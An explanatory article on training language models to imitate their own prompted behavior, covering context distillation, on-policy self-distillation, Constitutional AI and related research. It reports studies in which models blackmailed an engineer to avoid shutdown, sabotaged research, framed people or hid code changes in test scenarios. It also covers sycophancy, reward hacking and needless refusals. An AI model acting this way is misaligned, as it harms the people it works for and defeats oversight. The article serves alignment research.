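# Training language models to imitate their own behavior under a different prompt

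## How a prompt changes a model's behavior, and what it means to train toward that change

Several methods train a language model to imitate its own behavior in a different context. A developer records what the model does in one context, such as when careful instructions precede a question, and then trains it to do the same in another, such as when the instructions are missing. The model produces the answers it is trained on, so nobody writes them by hand. Since 2021, researchers have used this idea to make the effect of a long prompt permanent, to teach a model to do without a worked solution what it can do with one, to stop models from following a user's mistaken hints, and to keep them from learning to cheat in training.

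### What a prompt does

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. We write $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ for the probability of token $a$ after the text $c$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The text $c$ consists of the developer's instructions, the user's question, and whatever part of the answer the model has already written. An instruction affects the answer because it is part of $c$, and hints, typing errors, and opinions the user reveals affect it for the same reason.

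Multiple-choice questions show this at its simplest, because the whole answer is one token. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same questions twice, once bare and once with a line such as "I think the answer is B" on top. They read off the probabilities of the answer letters at the point where the answer was due. On questions that a model got right by itself, a line naming a wrong letter turned the answer to that letter 12 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the model. (These figures are for models that developers had already trained into assistants.)

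Suppose that, given the bare question, the model assigns the right letter C a probability of 70 percent and the wrong letter B 20 percent, which is odds of 3.5 to 1 for C. If the user's remark shifts the log-odds by 2 toward B, the odds become roughly 2 to 1 for B and the answer flips. If the model had started at 98 percent for C and 1 percent for B, the same shift would leave C ahead by 13 to 1, and the printed answer would stay the same even though the log-odds had moved just as far. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Assistant training made the models more confident in their answers, so they flipped less often, but it did not reduce the weight they gave the user's remark.

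Explicit instructions can greatly change the probabilities a model gives to the next word. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it meant another, for example "letter" as "mouse", then had it complete sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0 to 59 percent and cut that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 percent. A single later sentence that used the words the other way round could reverse the preference again.

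How much a user's opinion changes a model's answer depends on the model and the wording. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions. Every model was most accurate when the user offered the right answer, less accurate when the user offered none, and least accurate when the user offered a wrong one. The most damaging phrasing attributed the wrong answer to user and model together ("We think the answer is…") and lowered average accuracy by 29 points, to 28 percent. Closed commercial models vary more. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven of them judge acts in short moral stories, after which a scripted user stated the opposite verdict. Compared with a replay without the user's line, verdicts shifted by 38 percentage points in GPT-5 mini and by 25.5 in Claude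 Sonnet 5, while those of Claude Opus 5 did not shift. The stories come with consensus labels, but Huang and Zhang do not treat these as the truth, so the shifts measure deference rather than error.

### From prompting to training

A prompt affects a model only while it is in the context, whereas fine-tuning has a lasting effect because it changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make each token in those answers more probable at its position. In distillation, a model called the teacher supplies the examples instead, and the model being trained is called the student. The teacher can supply either finished text or its full probability distribution at each position, which also includes the relative probabilities of the tokens it did not choose.

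Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt differs from training it to behave as if it had been given the prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote a prompt of 14 made-up conversations with a well-behaved assistant. They point out that such a prompt acts as a prior, while fine-tuning changes the probabilities the model assigns to text in general. A model fine-tuned on the 14 conversations might just assign higher probability to more of the same conversations. The developer wants the behavior that the prompt brings out on other questions.

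Training toward a teacher needs a number for how far away the student still is. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence between the teacher and the student is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The order matters because the forward divergence, with the teacher first, averages over the teacher's outputs, while the reverse divergence, with the student first, averages over the student's.

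Take a teacher that refuses a certain request 80 percent of the time and a student that refuses it 30 percent of the time, and ignore everything else about the answers. Then

$$D(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student}) = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.53 \text{ nats},$$

$$D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}) = 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58 \text{ nats}.$$

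Both divergences fall to zero when the student also refuses 80 percent of the time. With numbers like these, the choice between them makes little difference, but it makes a large difference at the extremes. If the student refuses only once in a thousand tries, the forward divergence jumps to about 5.0 nats, while the reverse divergence rises to 1.6 and can hardly go higher, however rare the refusals become. The forward divergence therefore penalizes a student heavily for not doing something the teacher does, while the reverse divergence penalizes it for doing what the teacher would almost never do. For example, if the teacher always refuses, the reverse divergence is infinite for any student that sometimes complies.

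A second difference appears when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a teacher distribution that has two humps and a student that can form only one. Minimizing the forward divergence stretches the student's hump across both of the teacher's, which puts much of its probability between them, where the teacher puts little. Minimizing the reverse divergence fits the student to one of the two humps. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, prefer the reverse direction because a student trained to cover everything its teacher might write can end up with overly broad distributions and invented facts. When the teacher has a fault, the reverse direction can help or hurt, because a student that keeps only the more common of two habits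 loses the fault if it is the rarer one and keeps it otherwise.

### Sampling in one context, training in another

In classical distillation, the teacher and the student are different models, often a large one and a small one. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) start with two identical copies of one model. One template turns a raw task into the teacher's prompt and another turns the same task into the student's prompt, so the student can learn only from the difference between the two prompts. The other methods of self-imitation share this scheme.

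The target context is the input under which the model produces the behavior to be copied. The training context is the input under which the model learns to reproduce it. What the model itself produced in the target context, whether a finished answer or a distribution over next tokens, is a self-target. Training then changes $\theta$ so as to shrink the gap between

$$\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid \text{target context}) \quad\text{and}\quad \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{training context}).$$

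The families of methods differ mainly in how they choose the two contexts.

| Family | Target context | Training context | Change from target to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | The question with instructions or examples | The question alone | Prompt removed |
| On-policy self-distillation | The question with a worked solution or feedback | The question alone | Information removed |
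| Consistency training with counterfactual targets | The question without a misleading cue | The question with the cue | Cue added |
| Recontextualization | The question under a prompt that discourages a fault | The question under a prompt that permits or requests it | Prompt made worse |

These families overlap. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method by Chua and colleagues, which adds a misleading cue to the training context, and observed that it can count as a kind of recontextualization. In every row, the developer relies on the model behaving better in the target context than in the training context.

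In off-policy training, the student learns from text it did not write, here the teacher's answers in the target context. This is simple, and the developer can inspect the answers before training. But the student practices continuing the teacher's sentences, while in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake early in a calculation, its training has not covered how to continue from there. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from robotics-style imitation learning in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's path can lead to a total error on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, because one mistake can spoil all the steps after it.

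In on-policy training, the student writes the answer in the training context. The teacher then reads that answer in the target context and gives its next-token probabilities at each position, so the student gets corrections where it goes wrong. But the teacher has to predict the next token in text it would not have written, and Song and Zheng report evidence that a fixed teacher's continuations in mathematics become less accurate as the student's preceding text gets longer. Training can also give little guidance on behavior the student rarely produces. For example, a student that refuses once in a thousand tries will rarely write the opening of a refusal, so the teacher has few chances to guide the rest of one. In practice, off-policy training often uses the forward divergence and on-policy training the reverse, but the two choices are independent.

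The teacher's weights can be frozen or updated during training. A frozen teacher keeps the weights with which training began, so the target doesn't change. An updated teacher either shares the student's weights at every step or uses a moving average of the student's recent weights. Comparisons disagree on which is better. In experiments with demonstrations and feedback that Song and Zheng review, a frozen teacher was stable but weaker, sharing weights directly was unstable, and the moving average did best. But Ye and colleagues found that a frozen teacher beat a continuously updated one on medical questions and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The tasks and the teachers' extra information differed, so neither result settles the question. The choice also affects how faults spread, because an updated teacher can pick up faults that the student acquires during training, whereas a frozen teacher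 can pass on only the faults it started with.

### Why use the model as its own teacher

The literature has several common terms for the faults that developers hope to remove with these methods. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of the truth. A jailbreak wraps a forbidden request in text, such as a role-play, that gets a model to comply when it would refuse the direct request. Reward hacking is scoring well in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by writing a program that recognizes its tests and prints the expected results. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.

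Sycophancy, at least, remains ordinary behavior in commercial systems. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment with 1,500 participants in which a chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Their comparison with 102 other models from 17 companies showed this to be about average for the market, with no upward trend over time. (The advice still drew users with opposite leanings closer together, so slanted advice need not make people more extreme.)

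Sycophancy and jailbreaks depend on text in the prompt that a developer can delete to get a better target context with little effort. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment often don't depend on any such text, in which case the developer has to construct a better context, for example by adding an instruction not to exploit the tests.

Self-targets are attractive partly because they cost little to produce. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) notes that methods of this kind scale easily because they need few or no human labels. A frontier developer may also have no stronger model to supply the targets. Self-targets also stay current, because fresh answers from the current model follow whatever guidelines that model has already learned. A fixed set of example answers reflects the guidelines in force when it was written, so if the policy later changes, the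 developer is still training toward the old one.

Irpan and colleagues, who make this argument, add that training on answers from an older, weaker model may make a newer one worse. Their evidence is mixed. In training to reduce sycophancy, answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo were worse targets than the trained model's own answers in nearly every comparison. In training against jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well with answers from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash as with its own, and it did better with the older answers on one test of harmless requests. The older answers may have done no harm here because Gemini 2.0 Flash is only one generation behind.

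All of these advantages depend on the model behaving well in the target context. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they tested could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only prompts on which the model's original behavior was safe. This filter works for refusals, which are easy to recognize, but less well for slanted judgments or plausible falsehoods. The more carefully people have to check the answers, the less human labeling work the methods save.

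Africa and Mani describe the general problem that a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. If a model answers D to a bare question whose right answer is C, training it to answer D whatever the user suggests makes it more consistent but no more accurate. It also makes it harder for a user who suggests C to correct the model. This raises the questions of what happens when the teacher is wrong and whether anyone could tell from the trained model.

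## Context distillation: making the effect of a prompt permanent

Context distillation, the oldest of these methods, trains a model to behave without a prompt the way it behaves with it. Askell and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to avoid the drawbacks of a long prompt. Their models could take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, and their prompt, 14 made-up conversations totaling 4,600 words, left about 1,500 tokens for everything else. Processing the same conversations also took memory and computation every time the model was used.

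### Copying what a prompt does

Call the prompt $C$ and the model's starting weights $\theta_0$. Askell and colleagues trained the model to minimize the loss

$$L(\theta) = D\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(X \mid C)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $X$ is text from a large corpus. This is the forward divergence, with the prompted model as teacher and the unprompted model as student. In practice both read the same text $x$, and the loss adds up the differences between their next-token predictions at every position $t$:

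$$\sum_t D\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid C, x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The teacher's weights stay frozen. Neither copy writes anything during training, so the self-targets are distributions over next tokens in text that already existed.

Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this prompt predicts that 64 comes next, so context distillation would teach the model to open with 64 when the prompt is absent. Fine-tuning on the list would instead teach the model that texts tend to look like 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model would become very good at continuing a count, but it would never learn to open a new text with 64, however long the training lasted.

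To distill the real prompt, Askell and colleagues used half ordinary pretraining text and half Stack Exchange questions and answers formatted as conversations. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, over this text with the prompt in front. At each position they stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens and grouped all the others into one category. Then they trained models of every size on these stored probabilities. The largest model was therefore learning from itself, while the smaller ones also had the benefit of a larger teacher.

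The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, but not all. One test used 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labeled toxic, and an automated detector scored how toxic the models' continuations were. Without any intervention, larger models wrote more toxic text. Prompting and distillation both lowered the scores, by about the same amount in the larger models.

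The size of that drop is hard to interpret because the plain models got only the opening of a sentence, while the prompted and distilled models got a request to finish the sentence in a non-toxic way. Some of the improvement may come from that request. The comparison between prompting and distillation is more reliable because both kinds of model got the same wording.

When contract workers compared answers from the prompted and distilled models side by side, they preferred the prompted model about 53 percent of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation had made the model slightly worse. Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt also became much smaller when the researchers put two short sample conversations before each test question.

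The most important result for the question of inheritance is that the prompt raised scores on the harmlessness questions, and more so in larger models. None of its 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The assistant in them was just polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written the conversations ad hoc, before any of the tests existed. The model had apparently inferred a character from the examples and extended it to situations they didn't cover.

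That was a welcome surprise, but the loss doesn't favor welcome effects over unwelcome ones. Context distillation copies everything the prompt does to the model's predictions, whether or not the developer intended it, so reading the prompt isn't enough to find out what the student will learn. If a model associates politeness in assistants with agreeing with people, a prompt full of polite conversations will make it more likely to agree with people, and distillation will make that permanent too.

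### Leaving out the reasoning

Snell and colleagues widened the method in 2022 by removing part of the answer as well as part of the prompt. Their teacher gets detailed instructions and writes out its working on a scratch-pad before it gives a final answer. A function $f$ then cuts the working away, and the student learns to produce the final answer directly. For questions $x$ from a set $\mathcal{D}$, with prompt templates $T_{\text{teacher}}$ and $T_{\text{student}}$, training maximizes

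$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid T_{\text{teacher}}(x))}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big(f(y) \mid T_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\big].$$

For example, the teacher added two eight-digit numbers step by step, and the student trained on only the problem and the final sum. After enough problems, the student could add without a scratch-pad and use this skill on other questions that required addition.

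The developer needs only problems for this, not correct answers, so the training doesn't check the sums. If the teacher drops a carry, the student learns the wrong result without the working in which someone could have spotted the mistake.

Context distillation can preserve much of a prompt's effect. In one experiment, Snell and colleagues gave the teacher task instructions with examples and gave the student only the raw input, which initially left the student with no indication of the task. Training raised the student's average score across ten tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. This closed about three quarters of the gap, and the student read only one eleventh as many tokens as the teacher. In another experiment, the teacher's prompt included explanations of why certain answers were right or wrong. The student tended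 to gain more on tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher more (correlation 0.75), but not every task benefited.

A model can also learn to associate distilled behavior with the wrong feature of the input. Snell and colleagues trained a model to associate four tasks with index numbers, so that it could identify the task from the number alone. They then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number had appeared only with texts from its own task, the model performed the task correctly 68 percent of the time with the right number and 61 percent of the time with a wrong one. It had learned to recognize the task from the kind of text and mostly ignored the number. After the researchers mixed the texts, accuracy was 70 percent with the right number and fell to 16 percent with a wrong one. A developer who distills a safety prompt using only blatantly hostile requests runs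 the same risk, because the model may learn to react to how such requests look.

### How developers took it up

Anthropic built a version of the idea into Constitutional AI, a procedure that replaces human labels for harmful answers with a short list of written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model trained only to be helpful requests designed to draw out harmful answers. They asked it to criticize its answer using one of 16 principles, picked at random, and then to rewrite the answer. They did this four times for each of 182,831 requests, removed the criticisms and instructions, and trained a model on the bare requests paired with the rewritten answers. This student was a pretrained model without the helpfulness training, so it was not quite identical to the teacher. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers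 were generally less harmful, and larger models did nearly as well without the criticism step. People who talked with the trained model found it less harmful than the helpful-only model, though more harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, improved it a good deal further. By then, Bai and colleagues no longer started reinforcement learning from context-distilled models, because reinforcement learning made a much bigger difference than context distillation.

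Meta found that it had to filter the answers it used as training targets. When training the chat model described in *Llama 2* (2023), the developers put a short instruction to be "responsible" or "wise" in front of provocative prompts, then trained the model on its own answers without the instruction. Where annotators had labeled the type of risk, a template for handling that type worked even better. But the instruction caused needless refusals on ordinary requests, so the developers used the method only on provocative prompts. Even on those, it could turn a good answer into vague expressions of concern. They therefore kept a new answer only if a safety reward model, trained on human comparisons to score answers, rated it above the original. A poor answer can pass this filter if the original was worse, and the filter can't catch faults that the reward model doesn't score. In one example from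 the paper, the template asked the model to refute the claim that the moon landing was faked and to give sourced evidence. The model refused the request and recommended credible sources without naming any. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta still used a safety prompt in its evaluations after distillation, because the prompt improved safety further.

OpenAI applied context distillation to models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the developers put the relevant part of the company's safety policy in the prompt, let the model reason about a request and answer it, and then train the model on both the reasoning and the answer with the policy removed. Snell's team discarded the reasoning, but OpenAI keeps it so that the model learns to recall the policy and apply it to new cases. This was apparently the first use of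 context distillation to produce detailed reasoning about safety rules, according to *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026). A reward model with access to the policy filters the examples and later scores answers during reinforcement learning, so a type of bad answer that it overlooks can pass the filter and then earn reward. The published comparisons, in which OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, come from models that had gone through both stages, so they don't isolate the effect of the distillation. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports the same step for GPT-5, with an added instruction to choose between a direct answer, a high-level one and a refusal that offers alternatives.

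### Which targets work: teaching Claude why

None of these projects compared different kinds of self-targets on the same failure in much detail. Anthropic later made that comparison, after finding that models from many developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the short version of the study.

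In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the misbehavior to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was chat, but in the dilemmas the model was an agent that read email and used tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the scenarios when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

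The researchers measured misbehavior on three honeypots, which are tests that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The unethical options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose them 22 percent of the time on average. As a first remedy, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, collected the model's responses, and used a judge model to discard every response that took the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts only lowered the rate to 15 percent, even though each transcript showed the right action in a situation much like the test.

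Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's regular training, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good behavior in such situations. A filter with the same weaknesses as the student will tend to keep targets it should remove.

The researchers then tried context distillation. They added instructions to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) while collecting responses, then removed those instructions before training. In the best version, they told the model to be open about its uncertainty, to oppose deception, and to object loudly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. Combined with the same filter to remove responses in which the model misbehaved, this cut misbehavior to about 3 percent. Nearly tripling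 the data reduced it to about 1 percent.

Since the filter had removed the bad actions from both datasets, the difference must lie in the rest of the text. Two published samples illustrate this. In one generated without the added instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats spends most of its answer on the repair job and a rival system's poor record, then declines to sabotage the rival. In one generated with them, the AI reasons that changing performance data would be falsification and decides to object to the flawed evaluation through proper channels. It also describes itself as "explicitly opposed to deception", which closely follows the wording of the hidden instruction. Because the instruction is removed before training, the student trains on that sentence as a plain statement about itself.

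Kutasov and colleagues conclude that good reasoning in the targets matters more than good actions alone. The results were similar when each dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain them. But the instructions could also have changed the tone of the responses or the range of options the model considered, and either might explain the results. Whatever the cause, a developer who checks only whether each target ends in the right decision misses most of what the student will learn.

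The most efficient dataset looked nothing like the honeypots. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI has no tools to misuse and nothing of its own at stake. A cybersecurity architect for a power grid, for example, asks whether automated defenses should be free to act without human approval in more cases. The targets draw on a document that sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have, which the company has published as *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The researchers built the dataset in six steps:

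1. They split the constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. Claude invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each situation.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and rewrote it.
5. Claude answered with an added system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. A fresh copy of Claude read the conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

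Just 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result of 85 million tokens of honeypot data.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Honeypot-like scenarios, bad actions filtered out (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with instructions added for sampling and removed for training | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
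| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice without the rewriting of prompts (step 4) | 2% |
| Advice without the rewriting of answers (step 6) | 19% |

The answers in the last row were already products of context distillation. Claude wrote them under a system prompt about the constitution, and the training data left that prompt out. On the honeypot scenarios, this technique had cut misbehavior from 22 to 3 percent, but here it barely helped. Perhaps moderately better targets are enough when the training situations closely resemble the test, and better reasoning matters more when they don't. The study doesn't settle this, but it shows that writing answers under a good instruction and then removing the instruction for training guarantees little by itself.

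The rewriting step resembles the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, in that the model revises a draft to follow a principle. Claude Sonnet 4 did this rewriting itself. It had misbehaved in 22 percent of the honeypots, yet when given a draft and the relevant rule, it wrote training examples that nearly eliminated the misbehavior. This is strong evidence for the main hope behind self-imitation, that a model can often judge better than it acts by default. The method works only for faults that the model recognizes when it looks for them. If Claude had misunderstood a passage of the constitution, it would presumably have rewritten 3 million tokens of advice to fit the misunderstanding.

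Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which is a different technique from context distillation. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The benefits of the different kinds of training added up.

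### When training gets close to the test

Training on scenarios like the honeypot test lowered the score on that test, but it did not reduce misbehavior on held-out automated audits, which cover a wider range of problems in situations unlike the training data. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of test scenarios and in 20 percent of unrelated situations. Training it on near copies of the test scenarios might reduce the test rate to 1 percent but leave the rate elsewhere at 20 percent. The test, which was accurate before the training, would then understate misbehavior elsewhere by a factor of 20, and a developer who looked only at the test would conclude that the problem had gone away.

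Something similar happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The experimental model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of the audit, ahead of the models trained on the honeypot data.

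The same test score can be stronger evidence about one model than about another. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that trained on honeypots like those in the test, so a perfect score from Haiku 4.5 is weaker evidence of good character than one from Opus 4.5. Even the later scores are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers tried many versions of their data and used the honeypots to choose between them. A test kept out of the training data can guide such choices for a while, but each choice favors whatever happens to do well on that particular test.

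New scenarios avoid this problem until developers train on them too. In follow-up work on agentic misalignment, Anthropic reported agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a human proxy. Researchers found these failures by exploring a broad range of simulated workplaces, after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test.

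## On-policy self-distillation: a better-informed copy of the model as teacher

Most developers who used context distillation collected finished answers written under a prompt and trained a model on them. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the answer instead, and a copy of the same model with extra information corrects it. Researchers call the extra information privileged context because the student will not have it when deployed. It can be a system prompt, a worked solution, or an error message from a failed program.

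### The training loop

A training step on one question $x$ goes as follows.

1. The student answers the question unaided, by sampling $y$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. The teacher receives the privileged context $c$, the question and the student's answer. It writes nothing. It processes the answer as though it were its own and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The training algorithm measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position and adjusts $\theta$ to bring them closer.
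4. The developer discards the answer, and the updated student writes new ones for the next questions.

At position $t$ of the student's answer, let $p_t$ be the student's distribution over the next token and $q_t$ the teacher's, which also depends on $c$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, Ye and colleagues, whose *On-Policy Context Distillation* appeared in February 2026, minimize the average divergence

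$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D(p_1\,\|\,q_1) + \dots + D(p_T\,\|\,q_T)}{T}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the questions and over the answers that the current student writes to them.

Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and the privileged context is an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The student, which is the model without the instruction, opens with "Sure" 70 percent of the time and with "I" (as in "I can't help") 20 percent of the time. The teacher, which is the same model with the instruction, opens with "Sure" 5 percent of the time and with "I" 90 percent. Training therefore makes the student less likely to open with "Sure" and more likely to open with "I". If the student does write "Sure", the teacher's probabilities for the second word take that into account, and may favor a word such as "but" that leads into a refusal.

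The teacher's full distribution is useful here because, as Song and Zheng point out, scoring only the word the student wrote can discourage "Sure" without indicating a good replacement. Ye and colleagues compare only the student's 256 most likely tokens at each position, so a lower-ranked token gets no direct encouragement.

Off-policy training can use the same comparison on different text. If $\ell(x, y)$ is the average divergence over the positions of an answer, then, as Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, set out,

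$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x)}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\ell(x,y)].$$

Off-policy and on-policy training differ only in whether the teacher or the student generates $y$. Suppose the unaided student makes a certain mistake in 30 percent of its solutions and the teacher makes it in 2 percent. Then only 2 percent of off-policy examples train the student on how to continue after that mistake, compared with 30 percent of on-policy examples.

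### Distilling prompts for medicine and hate speech

Ye and colleagues tested the method on system prompts that an automated search had optimized for answering multiple-choice medical questions and for classifying posts as hateful or not. They call the second task safety, but it doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Each student trained for 50 steps against a frozen copy of itself that had the prompt. The off-policy baseline was ordinary context distillation on the teacher's answers.

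| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Hate speech, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
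| Hate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

On-policy training did better in five of the six comparisons. Each test had only 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single gap. The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of who wrote the training text, because the baseline used the forward divergence and the on-policy method used the reverse.

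On-policy training also reduced performance on other tasks less. When a 3-billion-parameter model learned the hate-speech prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, its medical accuracy was about 4 points higher than after off-policy training.

In another experiment, the models wrote their own privileged context. Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems, drew general lessons from its solutions without being told whether those solutions were correct, and then served as a teacher with the lessons in its prompt. The student, which did not have the lessons in its prompt, improved from 75.0 to 79.7 percent accuracy. But the lessons can be wrong. One published lesson from Frozen Lake, a game in which the player must avoid holes, describes the holes as walls. This mistake does little harm because the player should avoid both, but the version of the experiment without a filter would not have stopped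 a more harmful one.

### Safety training without the loss of reasoning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at mathematics and programming, an effect researchers call the safety tax. One explanation is that the example refusals come from people or other models, so the model also learns an unfamiliar way of reasoning. ThinkSafe (Lee et al., 2026) addresses this with context distillation. The model answers harmful requests under an instruction to refuse, a safety classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model trains on the remaining answers without the instruction.

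*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ThinkSafe still incurs some of the safety tax because it trains on fixed text. In the paper's method, OPSA, the student answers without extra instructions, and a frozen copy of the model corrects its answers. The copy is given one instruction that steers it toward refusing harmful requests and another that steers it toward helping with harmless ones.

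A refusal instruction helps only if it changes what the teacher does. Fu and colleagues therefore wrote 30 instructions and measured each one's teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests on which it changed the model's answer from unsafe to safe. They then trained each of three models with three of these instructions, whose flip rates ranged from 9 to 78 percent. In every model, a higher flip rate led to a less harmful student. This order would appear by chance in one model out of six, but it appeared in all three.

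The main comparison covered five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues also ran SafeChain, which trains on a larger model's answers. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for needless refusals. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Training | Author of the training text | Safety | Reasoning |
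|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | A 70-billion-parameter model | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | The model, mostly under a refusal instruction for harmful requests | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | The student, without instructions | 89.7 | 67.9 |

The tax fell from about 3.5 points with ThinkSafe to less than half a point with OPSA. Some of this improvement may come from OPSA's carefully chosen instruction or its use of full probability distributions as targets, since ThinkSafe had neither.

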